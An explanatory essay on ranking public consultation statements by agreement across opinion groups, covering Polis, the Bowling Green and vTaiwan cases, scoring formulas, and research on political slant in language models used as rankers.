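# Ranking public statements by agreement across opinion groups as a check on language model slant

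## How public statements are collected and put in order

In a public consultation, a government or another organisation asks people for their views before it decides something. Many consultations now run online and collect the answers as statements, which are short texts that other participants can agree with, disagree with or skip. A large consultation produces thousands of statements, more than most officials will ever read, so their order matters a good deal. One way to order them is by participants' votes. Polis, an open-source web platform that dates from 2012, can rank statements by how widely people from different camps endorse them. Another way is to have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick out the statements that deserve attention.

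### A consultation in Kentucky

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask people how it should grow. The county, whose main city is Bowling Green, has around 150,000 residents and may have 233,000 by 2050. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time there could answer a single open question. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*, the question was what they wanted to see in the county over the next 25 years. Between 14 February and 17 March, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*.

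The body that sets up a Polis consultation, called the convener, writes the first statements so that the earliest visitors have something to vote on, and moderates the rest. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined the records of 119 Polis consultations and found that the median convener prepared 23 first statements. The median consultation ended with 128 statements and 332 participants, so Bowling Green's was unusually large.

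A Polis participant follows a link and sees a card with one statement, which they can agree with, disagree with or pass on. After each vote, the next card appears. Below the card is a box where participants can add a statement of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Polis counts the author as agreeing with it. Participants can't reply to one another, because the platform's makers left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to take a discussion off topic (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

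The convener can approve each new statement before others see it, or let everything through and remove statements afterwards. Either way, moderation can remove a large share of the statements. Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported for the local newspaper that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March and that moderation had reduced these to nearly 3,500, mostly by removing repeats. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped to run the project, gave the final number as 3,940 in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*.

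Polis uses a weighted lottery to choose which statement a participant sees next. According to *Comment Routing*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the platform, a statement is more likely to be drawn if it helps to show where participants stand, looks likely to build consensus, or is new. Gelauff calculated from the source code that, after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be drawn as an equally divisive one that everyone rejected. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal chances, so part of the voting in Bowling Green may have used an unweighted random draw.

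In the consultations that Gelauff studied, the median participant spent about four minutes in their first session and cast 28 votes, and only about one participant in twelve is known to have returned for another session. Where conveners freely accepted new statements, the median participant voted on 15 percent of the statements available.

After voting closed in Bowling Green, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the statements into topics and wrote summaries. Volunteers in eight working groups then read the public's input alongside their own ideas and drafted recommendations. InnoEngine, a local consultancy, turned these recommendations into nine priority initiatives, with guidance from a steering committee. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented the initiatives to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on 30 April 2026. None of the nine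 is a resident's statement in its original words, so the ordering of the statements could influence only what material the volunteers noticed when they drafted their recommendations.

### The vote matrix

Polis stores the votes in a vote matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A blank cell means the person never voted on that statement. Here is an invented example about ride-hailing, with six people and four statements.

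| | Ride-hailing drivers are safer than taxi drivers | App drivers should follow every taxi rule | Anyone who carries paying passengers needs liability insurance | The city should run its own booking app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | | 0 |
| Chloe | +1 | | +1 | |
| Dev | +1 | | | +1 |
| Eva | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Femi | −1 | +1 | | −1 |

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev vote alike on the first statement, and Eva and Femi vote the other way. They form two opinion groups, which are sets of participants with similar voting records. Polis finds these groups with a clustering algorithm. If the county clerk ranked statements by agree votes, the one about safer drivers would come first with four. But it also divides the groups most cleanly, since everyone in the larger group agrees with it and everyone in the smaller group disagrees. The insurance statement has only three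 agree votes, but they come from both groups and nobody opposes it. Bridging-based ranking would put it first, because this method orders items by the support they get from people who otherwise disagree.

It would do so on little evidence, since Eva's is the only vote on insurance from the smaller group, and Femi might well have disagreed. Any score has to allow for the blanks. A third of the cells in this matrix are empty, and real matrices have far more blanks. In Bowling Green, a full matrix would have held about 31 million votes (7,890 people times 3,940 statements), but people cast only about a million, roughly 3 percent of that.

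In 2015, the Taiwanese civic-technology project vTaiwan held a real consultation on the same subject, using Polis to ask how the government should regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of participants with fewer than seven votes, Small and colleagues had 98 statements and 1,238 participants. These participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer and whether the company already faced enough regulation, but both wanted fair rules and compulsory liability insurance. Wording also affected agreement. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

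These shared points helped to set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August 2015, which according to Shareable included Uber, government ministries, Taipei's largest taxi operator and a drivers' association. Tang, a civic technologist who helped to moderate the meeting, recorded the outcome that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but only yellow taxis may pick people up off the street. This is much more specific than "fair rules", at least partly because of the negotiation that followed the vote. The case is therefore better evidence that cross-group ranking can find a starting point than that it can find a settlement.

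### Why the order matters

Reading all 3,940 of Bowling Green's statements at ten seconds each would take almost eleven hours. Few council members, reporters or volunteers will do that. Most will read only the top of whatever list they receive, or perhaps the top of each topic, and will never see a statement in position 2,000. An unsorted list has the same problem, because it shows statements in the order they were submitted and so favours people who submitted early.

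*Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction published by the Catalan peace institute ICIP, starts with a facilitator who receives proposals, possibly thousands, from groups in conflict and must decide which to make most visible when reporting back. Polis leaves this choice to readers of its standard report, who can sort all statements by group-informed consensus, a score that multiplies together each group's estimated agreement rate.

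### Reading the texts or counting the votes

A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or select texts. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT model a set of statements and asked it to pick the one that best expresses common ground. The simple version of the prompt contained only the statements, and a second version added voters' rankings of them. The voters were personas played by ChatGPT, so the experiment illustrates the method better than it tests it on a real public. Other text-based tools score qualities instead of positions. For example, Jigsaw offers classifiers that rate online comments for compassion, curiosity, nuance or respect.

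Ranking statements by their text takes minutes, works on statements that nobody has voted on yet, and can recognise when two differently worded statements make the same demand. Polis can do none of this from its matrix of votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* states that the clustering uses no natural language processing, which is why the platform worked in Traditional Chinese without any adaptation. The clustering treats every column of votes the same way, whatever the statement says.

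The main argument for using votes is accountability. It is hard to explain why a model ranks one text above another, and ICIP considers such classifiers less suitable where procedural fairness is critical. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) goes further, arguing that a language model may help people say what they mean but must not decide which of their views other people see, because citizens should be able to redo the calculation that determined what they saw. A score calculated from votes can in principle meet that standard, but Polis currently meets it only in part. Its measure of group-informed consensus depends on the opinion groups it reports, and Gelauff could not reproduce those groups from the data it exports.

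Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to the vote-based method because people ordinarily reach consensus by talking to each other, whereas Polis extracts a pattern from the votes of people who never spoke. Connor cites the leader of a Dutch civic association who gave up on Polis after one trial because the supposed consensus statements had no substantive connection with one another. This seems right as a complaint about the word "consensus", but it has less force against using the votes to decide what a meeting should discuss, as vTaiwan did.

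Some projects combine the two methods. In Bowling Green, residents' votes supplied the agreement figures, while Gemini sorted the statements by topic and wrote the summaries that busy readers would see first. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) had already combined bridging-based ranking with GPT-4 tools in a process for drafting policy from public input.

### Where bridging-based ranking came from

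The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from social media. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued for the approach in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, published by the Belfer Center in May 2022. He criticised engagement-based ranking, which shows users whatever they are most likely to click, comment on or share. Ovadya argued that this rewards divisive behaviour with attention, which people can turn into money and power, and so shapes which politicians and journalists succeed. A platform could instead reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including posts on divisive topics.

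Ovadya also compared the idea with other proposed reforms. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. "Middleware" (outside software that filters a platform's content for its users) and letting users choose their own ranking would still reward people who seek to divide, unless these systems included bridging. In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea from social media feeds to other systems that direct people's attention, including Polis.

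Polis used a similar method before the term "bridging-based ranking" existed. Small and colleagues published its cross-group score, group-informed consensus, in 2021, and Polis's makers soon adopted the new term. *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022) lists group-informed consensus and the method behind Twitter's Birdwatch as bridging-based ranking algorithms. Birdwatch, now Community Notes on X, lets users write notes that add context to posts they think are misleading. A note appears publicly only if the algorithm finds that people at both ends of the political spectrum are likely to rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have tested the feature.

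Outside social media, the Alliance for Middle East Peace used cross-group approval in online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to arrive at five demands, each with over 90 percent support on both sides. Local and national governments have used Polis or its offshoots in places including Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Warren County has since reanalyzed its own votes for its next comprehensive plan. The analysis, which BG 2050 (2026) updated in April, uses a "Consensus Index" that measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across clusters of respondents. The index separates ideas that most clusters like from those that most dislike and those that divide them. Sidewalks and safer crossings did very well, but branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital" did not.

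Ovadya proposed bridging as a remedy for division. Using it to check language models for slant is a later and separate idea. Model slant is a model's systematic tendency to rank one political side's statements higher than a stated neutral standard would. Votes from opposing groups seem to guard against this because no model casts them, but a model may still write some of the statements, sort them, or fill in votes that people did not cast. Whether the final order is then free of the model's slant is an open question.

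The votes may also introduce a bias. People agree more easily with a vague platitude than with a precise clause, and ICIP warns that ranking by diverse approval can lift vague statements to the top. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that in four Polis datasets, more ambiguous statements had no more cross-group support than clear ones, and sometimes had less. A bias toward the political centre would be a separate problem, because a centrist proposal can be specific. The questions are therefore whether ranking by agreement across groups removes a model's slant, and whether it replaces that slant with another bias.

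## What slant means when a model ranks statements

Suppose a town council asks a language model to pick the ten most important statements from a consultation, and seven of the ten call for more public spending. This may be because the model has a left-wing slant, because most residents want more spending, or because the people who asked for it wrote clearer statements. Telling these explanations apart requires first deciding what a neutral list would look like.

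### A definition that people can measure

Model slant is a systematic departure from a stated neutral standard. One way to measure it in the top k statements on a list is:

slant = (left-wing share of the model's top k) − (left-wing share of the standard's top k)

If seven of the model's top ten statements are left-wing and the standard would have put five there, the gap is +20 percentage points. A negative gap means the model favours the right. The gap is averaged over many sets of statements. Left-wing statements can displace statements with no clear side instead of right-wing ones, so it is safer to calculate the right-wing gap as well.

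Slant has to be systematic because any single list can tilt by chance. A gap counts as slant only if it persists across repeated runs, different statement orders and different topics. Someone also has to label the statements, which is easy for rent control but hard for much of what residents write in a local consultation. For example, the statements about sidewalks and safer crossings that did well in Bowling Green have no obvious link to any party.

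*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias can't be clearly defined, because it usually means a deviation from neutrality, which has no clear definition itself. This is a good reason to stop talking about a model's bias in general. The argument is weaker against a claim that names its standard, because a reader who rejects that standard can choose another and redo the calculation.

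The senior experts interviewed for *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also gave up on a single measure. They settled on a flowchart that sorts prompts to an AI system by type and applies separate editorial rules to each, since a balanced answer looks different for different kinds of question. Ranking statements is a different task from answering questions, and it needs its own standard.

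### Three neutral standards

One possible standard of neutrality is equal treatment of mirror-image statements. A tester writes pairs that make opposite demands in the same form, and a neutral model should rank the left-wing statement first about as often as the right-wing one. A second possible standard is public support, which ranks statements by the share of the whole population that agrees with them. A third ranks statements by the approval of a balanced panel, which gives each political side equal weight however many supporters it has.

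These standards can disagree about just two statements. Imagine a town where 70 percent of residents are left-wing and 30 percent are right-wing.

| Statement | Left-wing residents who agree | Right-wing residents who agree | Agreement in the whole town | Agreement in a balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the property tax to run more buses | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| Run fewer buses to cut the property tax | 30% | 90% | 48% | 60% |

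The town-wide figure weights the two sides 70 to 30 and the panel weights them equally, so public support puts the tax rise first, while the balanced panel puts the tax cut first. Equal treatment requires each to come first half the time. A model that always prefers the tax rise has no slant by the standard of public support, but a left-wing slant by the other two. A model that alternates passes the mirror-image test, but it ranks the tax cut too high by the standard of public support and too low by that of the balanced panel.

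Mirror-image pairs, which are statements that make opposite demands, need no voters, so a convener could use them to test a model before a consultation opens. But the two statements in a pair may not be equally true, popular or well written. Public support has democratic appeal as a standard, but a list that follows it could leave out the smaller side altogether and still count as free of slant. Measuring public support also requires a representative sample, and people who follow a link to a Polis consultation are self-selected. A balanced panel protects the smaller side by giving 30 residents the same weight as 70, but its result depends on who decides what the sides are.

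Testing bridging-based ranking with the balanced panel is also circular, because the two measure nearly the same thing. If approval across opposing groups defines neutrality, a ranking by that approval will look neutral almost by definition. A fair test of whether votes remove a model's slant needs mirror-image pairs, or at least a separate panel whose votes were not used in the ranking.

Researchers have used versions of all these standards, mostly on tasks other than ranking. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping that approval balanced between them. In the study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of AI answers to politically charged questions from Reddit. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's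 did not. This evidence is large-scale, but it concerns what models write, which may differ from what they select when ranking statements.

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used equal shares as one benchmark. It sorted US political issues into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and tested whether each received 20 percent of the results. This standard is easy to inspect, but in a real consultation the good statements may not be evenly split across the categories. The study also had only four or five queries per chatbot.

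The mirror-image standard has the closest link to short statements. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) applied it to reward models, which score texts so that developers can train chatbots to produce higher-scoring ones. The researchers used TwinViews, a collection of paired left-wing and right-wing statements, and every open-source reward model they tested scored the left-wing statements higher on average. They then trained reward models to recognise factual truth, using data stripped of explicitly political content, and 11 of 12 results still favoured the left.

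A sceptic could reply that the left-wing statement in a pair may sometimes be more accurate or better put. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) shows this difficulty with news sources. Models seemed to favour right-leaning sources less, but a simple bias against the right no longer explained the results once the analysis controlled for how trustworthy each source was. Part of the argument is then about the trustworthiness ratings, which people also have to agree on.

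Language models given the same definition of neutrality can still score the same text differently. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral models a written definition under which a neutral text presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". The four models' scores for encyclopedia articles were usually within one point of each other, but exact agreement was only 34 percent for Wikipedia and 14 percent for Grokipedia, its AI-written rival. If a convener used one of these models to define neutral and another to do the ranking, some of the measured slant would come from the choice of models.

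### Why questionnaires are a poor guide

Most evidence that language models lean left comes from political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) criticises this work for relying on abstract tests designed for people rather than on tasks that resemble how people use the models.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) checked whether language models' questionnaire answers predict their decisions on real proposals. Barmettler gave 66 models the policy questions from Smartvote, which matches Swiss voters with candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. Barmettler then gave nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, official information about 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked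 them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time in the main condition, which left eight models to compare.

On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less and less with parties further right. The average correlation between a party's place on the left-right scale and its agreement with a model was −0.77, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34 and was not statistically significant for any single model. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referendums.

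Two models voted against most of the 48 proposals. Grok supported 3 and Mistral supported 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. A model with this tendency might rank residents' proposals higher if they call for less change. Its ranking would then look right-wing if most of the proposals were progressive and left-wing if most were conservative.

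The comparison has some weaknesses. The questionnaire offered four possible answers and the referendums only two, which affects how far agreement appears to fall, although Barmettler argues that it does not explain the change of direction. The models' training data may also have included the results of older referendums, so GPT-5.4's 98 percent match with the popular outcome could partly reflect memorization. Voting on a law is also different from choosing which statements deserve attention. Still, the result means that a model judge may itself favour the centre, in the sense of agreeing with middle parties, so any centrist bias may not be unique to cross-group ranking.

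Evidence from US rulemaking gives another reason not to infer a model's slant in ranking statements from its questionnaire answers. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had models comment on proposed federal rules and matched the models' points with those of real commenters across 558 rulemaking files. When a claim by GPT-5-mini addressed the same point as a real comment, it agreed with government commenters 65 percent of the time and with labour unions 48 percent of the time. Most models in the study agreed most with government or industry and least with unions, although left-wing questionnaire answers would suggest otherwise. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' tendency to argue from procedure and costs, as government and industry commenters do.

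The models also avoided outright opposition. Only 5.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a proposal, while 85.9 percent recommended changing it. Among people's claims, 30.4 percent opposed a proposal. The models in this experiment wrote claims rather than ranking them, so it can't show that a model would rank an angry objection below a polite amendment. It does suggest testing for such a preference separately from left-right slant, since opponents of a plan can come from either side.

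### What changes when a model has to judge

A model can give even-handed answers to a question and still favor one side when it has to compare two arguments. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1. They used ten datasets of questions on which people disagree, with topics ranging from moral dilemmas and personal tastes to immigration policy. Each question had two possible stances.

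Each model first answered the questions directly and could choose a neutral answer. A copy of the model then wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each stance, and the model judged the arguments. In one version, it compared the two arguments and could declare a tie. In another, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. The researchers swapped the order of the arguments in half the cases and limited their length because judges can favour a text for its position or length.

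All the models were less neutral when comparing pairs than when answering directly. Scoring arguments separately also reduced neutrality on controversial questions, though results on moral dilemmas and social norms varied by model. Judges often called a tie when both sides were well argued. On some current political disputes, such as citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they took a side based on constitutional precedent.

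Radharapu and colleagues counted ties, so their results show that judges take sides but not whether those sides are left or right. The arguments were also much longer than most consultation statements. When the researchers tested one-word stances instead, GPT-4o scored them very low because there was little to assess. Polis statements, which are at most 140 characters, fall between these lengths, and it is unclear how judges treat them.

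A ranking makes the problem worse in one respect, since it usually has no ties. If two statements seem equally good to a model, even a slight preference decides which goes on top. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, shows how this adds up. It gives each statement i a strength s, and assumes that

probability that i beats j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose all the statements are equally good, but the judge picks the left-wing one in 55 percent of left-right comparisons. Each left-wing statement then has a strength about 1.22 times that of each right-wing one (0.55 divided by 0.45). With enough comparisons, every left-wing statement ranks above every right-wing one. Real statements differ in quality, which would normally hide some of this effect, but a small lean in single comparisons can still become a large slant at the top of a list.

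*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to rank arguments from models' paired judgements. The best correlations with people's rankings were between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the measure. This agreement is moderate, and the models' own preferences could account for much of the remaining difference. The correlations alone don't show whether that difference comes from political preferences, differences over style or noise.

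Scoring each statement separately would avoid forcing the model to choose between them. But models may be worse at absolute judgements, at least on factual questions about politics. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasised ten policy issues. The correct answers came from researchers' coding of the parties' election manifestos. When the models compared four parties, they correctly named the one that had emphasised an issue most 58.1 percent of the time, against 22.2 percent for the best fixed guess. When they placed a single party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4 percent of the time, while giving the same answer to every question would have scored 37.9 percent.

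The experiment tested knowledge of manifestos, not political preference. Still, its results and those of Radharapu and colleagues favor different designs for a model judge. Comparisons may elicit more reliable knowledge from a model, but they also bring out its tendency to take sides. Placement accuracy rose to 95.6 percent when Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. A model ranking new statements by likely public support lacks these facts unless someone supplies votes. Whether a model can reliably predict votes that people did not cast is a further question.

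A model that scores texts for political lean can also have an off-centre scale. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, on one clearly left-wing text, one clearly right-wing text and one balanced text, using a scale from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). The average score was +50.1 for the left-wing text, −62.3 for the right-wing text and +15.5 for the balanced text.

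The judges easily separated left-leaning from right-leaning text, but they placed the balanced text on the left. There was only one text of each kind, so the supposedly balanced one may have leaned left. If the scale is off, correcting for it changes how other results look. For example, Claude's own answers to the benchmark's role-play scenarios averaged +24.8, only about 9 points to the left of the balanced text.

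Suppose a convener used these judges to find statements with scores close to zero. If the balanced text was truly balanced, the search would favour statements somewhat to the right of that text, so this scoring error shouldn't be called a left-wing slant in ranking. The judges' high agreement with one another (0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect) doesn't rule out the error, because judges that share an error also agree.

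### Position, length and rare views

A ranking can favour one side even when the model has no political preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for 12 kinds of bias, including preferences based on a text's position and length. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. If conservatives submitted their statements early and a model favoured the top of its input, the ranking would look right-wing. Shuffling the statements and repeating the ranking would remove this effect. Length bias is harder to remove because people write the statements, and one side may write longer ones.

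A model's bias towards statements in certain positions in its input can also hide a partisan bias. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 covered early speakers better, while the smaller models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was least affected by speaking order. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

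Phi-4's summaries represented left-of-centre speakers better than others, but the researchers could detect this only after they reduced the effect of speaking order by summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries. Before that, the model left out so many people because of when they spoke that party differences were hidden. The Claude models also represented left-of-centre speakers better, mainly by including more of what they had said. Leaving a speaker out of a summary has much the same effect as ranking a statement so low that nobody reads it.

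*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined how 18 models summarised public opinions. To look more closely at minority views, it collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. An evaluation model trained on people's ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

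Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed by no more than 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The two methods picked out mostly different people. One unusual opinion came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, which left-right slant would not explain.

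Neglect of rare views and partisan slant look the same when one side is small. If right-wing statements rank low in a mostly left-wing town, either could be the cause. Testing the model in a mostly right-wing town would help separate them, because a model that neglects rare views would rank left-wing statements low there, while a model with a left-wing slant would still favour them.

In this study, the specially trained evaluation model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, so small differences in score between individual summaries mean little. General-purpose models did worse, with correlations below 0.4 on every quality that people rated, including neutrality. This is a reason for caution about using an ordinary chatbot to judge whether its own or another model's selection was fair.

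### Direct tests are few

The ideal test would take statements from a real consultation, pair those that make opposite demands, shuffle them and ask several models to rank them repeatedly. It would then compare the rankings with votes from a separate panel. None of the studies above does this, but models already help select from what citizens submit. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses past votes and the text of project proposals to help cities shortlist ideas for spending public money. Other researchers have asked models to choose statements that express common ground, but choosing common ground well would not show whether a model treats the two sides' own demands equally.

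*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of political slant. It asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose the top 10 from sets of 100 posts written by people on Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers used six different prompts and repeated each combination 100 times. The models saw only the text of the posts. For Twitter/X, two other models inferred the posters' political leanings from their profiles and sample posts.

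Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 percent of the Twitter/X posts and left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 percent. Most of the rest came from authors whose leaning was unknown. In the models' selections, the left-leaning share rose by 9.0 percentage points on average, and the right-leaning share fell by 4.2. The direction was the same for all three companies' models, although Claude disfavoured right-leaning authors more strongly than the others did.

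Pagan and colleagues' averages imply that about 39 percent of the selected posts were by right-leaning authors and 27 percent by left-leaning authors. Posts by left-leaning authors appeared about 1.5 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. Right-leaning authors were still ahead, so the averages don't support the paper's claim that the selections "systematically invert" the platform's political composition.

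That comparison treats the makeup of the pool as neutral. In a consultation, the same standard would favor whichever side submitted more statements, including repeats. The test also labels each post by its author's politics, so a conservative's complaint about train delays would count as right-leaning content. The models strongly preferred posts about news and social concerns to posts about daily life. If left-leaning authors in this sample wrote more about the news, some of their advantage could come from subject matter. A mirror-image test would rule that out by holding the subject fixed.

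The study also found that models were more likely to select posts with high polarisation scores under almost every prompt. This seems to conflict with the centrist referendum votes in Switzerland, but both results could be right because selecting posts for a feed is a different task from deciding on a law. The polarisation score may also reflect whether a post is about politics. Its average on each platform was almost equal to the share of posts about news and social concerns: 0.45 and 45 percent on Twitter/X, 0.80 and 78 percent on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82 percent on Reddit.

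Prompt wording greatly affected the political gap. Asking for controversial posts raised the left-leaning share by about 17 points, while asking for posts likely to be popular left it almost unchanged. The prompt meant to be neutral, "Rank these posts", produced one of the stronger left-leaning gaps, so a vague instruction is no safer than a specific one. A convener who uses a model to rank statements therefore has to test the exact prompt as well as the model.

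## How agreement across groups is scored

A convener who ranks statements by votes has no prompt to test but still has to choose a formula, and different formulas can rank the same statements differently. Most formulas start from the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement. They differ in how they combine those shares into one number, which affects how much a small group's opposition counts.

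### Multiplying the groups' agreement rates

Polis uses group-informed consensus, which some papers call group-aware consensus. It first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agrees in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. Suppose 80 people form two groups of 60 and 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

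| | Agrees in the group of 60 | Agrees in the group of 20 | Agrees overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 48 | 14 | 62 | 0.54 |
| Statement B | 57 | 3 | 60 | 0.17 |

For statement A, the estimates are 49/62 and 15/22, or about 0.79 and 0.68, and their product is 0.54. For statement B, they are 58/62 and 4/22, or about 0.94 and 0.18, and their product is 0.17. Statement A has only two more supporters than B but about three times the score, because nearly all of B's support comes from the larger group. In Small and colleagues' published formula, "votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does.

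Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes has the same effect as giving each group two imaginary votes, one of which is an agreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives two reasons for this: the estimate for a group that hasn't voted is one half, and the calculation never divides by zero. The constants also stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. A group whose only vote is an agreement gets 0.67 instead of 1, while a group with 100 agreements out of 100 votes gets 0.99.

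In the ride-hailing example with six voters, the insurance statement had two agreements out of two votes in the larger group and one out of one in the smaller, so its score is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50. The claim that ride-hailing drivers are safer had four out of four in the larger group and none out of two in the smaller, which gives 5/6 × 1/4 = 0.21. The insurance statement ranks first, as it should under bridging-based ranking, but its score is well below 1 because it received only three votes.

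Because the default is one half, a statement that nobody has voted on scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 when there are two groups. This ranks it above both statement B and the claim about safer drivers. A convener who sorts by this score should therefore set aside statements with very few votes.

According to The Computational Democracy Project, even one small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, whatever the other groups think. The score is meant to favour statements with 70 to 80 percent support in every group over those that could win with the support of a couple of large groups alone. With three groups and the constants left out, 75 percent support in every group gives 0.42, while full support in two groups and 10 percent in the third gives 0.10.

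This protection is limited, because strong agreement in some groups can make up for the lack of a majority in another. If two groups agree unanimously and 45 percent of the third agrees, the score is 0.45, which is higher than the score of about 0.42 when 75 percent of each group agrees. The constants also weaken the veto of a very small group. If all twenty members of a group disagree, the group's estimate falls to 1/22, or about 0.05, but if the group has only three members, it falls only to 1/5.

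The score also depends on the number of groups. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, and a statement with 80 percent support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five. A score of 0.4 can therefore be poor in one consultation and excellent in another. Redrawing the groups within a single consultation can also change how the statements rank.

According to *Community by Design* (2025), the product "captures a crucial goal" but is "largely ad hoc".

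  Wanting support from every group doesn't by itself explain why anyone should multiply the rates, and other platforms combine them differently.

### Taking the lowest rate

Remesh is a platform for online dialogues in which participants answer open questions and then vote on one another's answers. It uses the minimum rule:

score = the lowest agreement rate in any group

Statement A would score 0.70 under this rule and statement B 0.15, so A ranks above B, as it does under the product. On Remesh, the organisers usually define the groups in advance instead of having an algorithm do it.

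*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule worked in the dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. More than 100 people took part between April and July 2024, in three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side and wanted the sides to have equal influence without turning people away. Comparing rates of agreement instead of head counts makes that possible. The process ended with ten statements that each had at least 84 percent support on every side.

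The minimum rule is stricter than the product because strong support in one group can't compensate for weak support in another. Under the minimum rule, a statement with 60 percent support in both groups scores 0.60, the same as one with 60 percent in one group and 100 percent in the other. The product would give them 0.36 and 0.60. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, which applied the minimum rule to pairs of Polis groups, calls it conservative for this reason.

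The rule becomes less reliable when there are many groups. Suppose that 80 percent of a population supports a statement, with no real differences between groups, and that the convener has ten groups of ten people each. There is still about a 72 percent chance that at least one group will show support of 60 percent or less. Konya and colleagues had this problem when they divided participants by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side. Low predicted agreement in one subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict, even if that prediction was wrong. Remesh predicts the votes that people did not cast and includes them when it calculates agreement rates.

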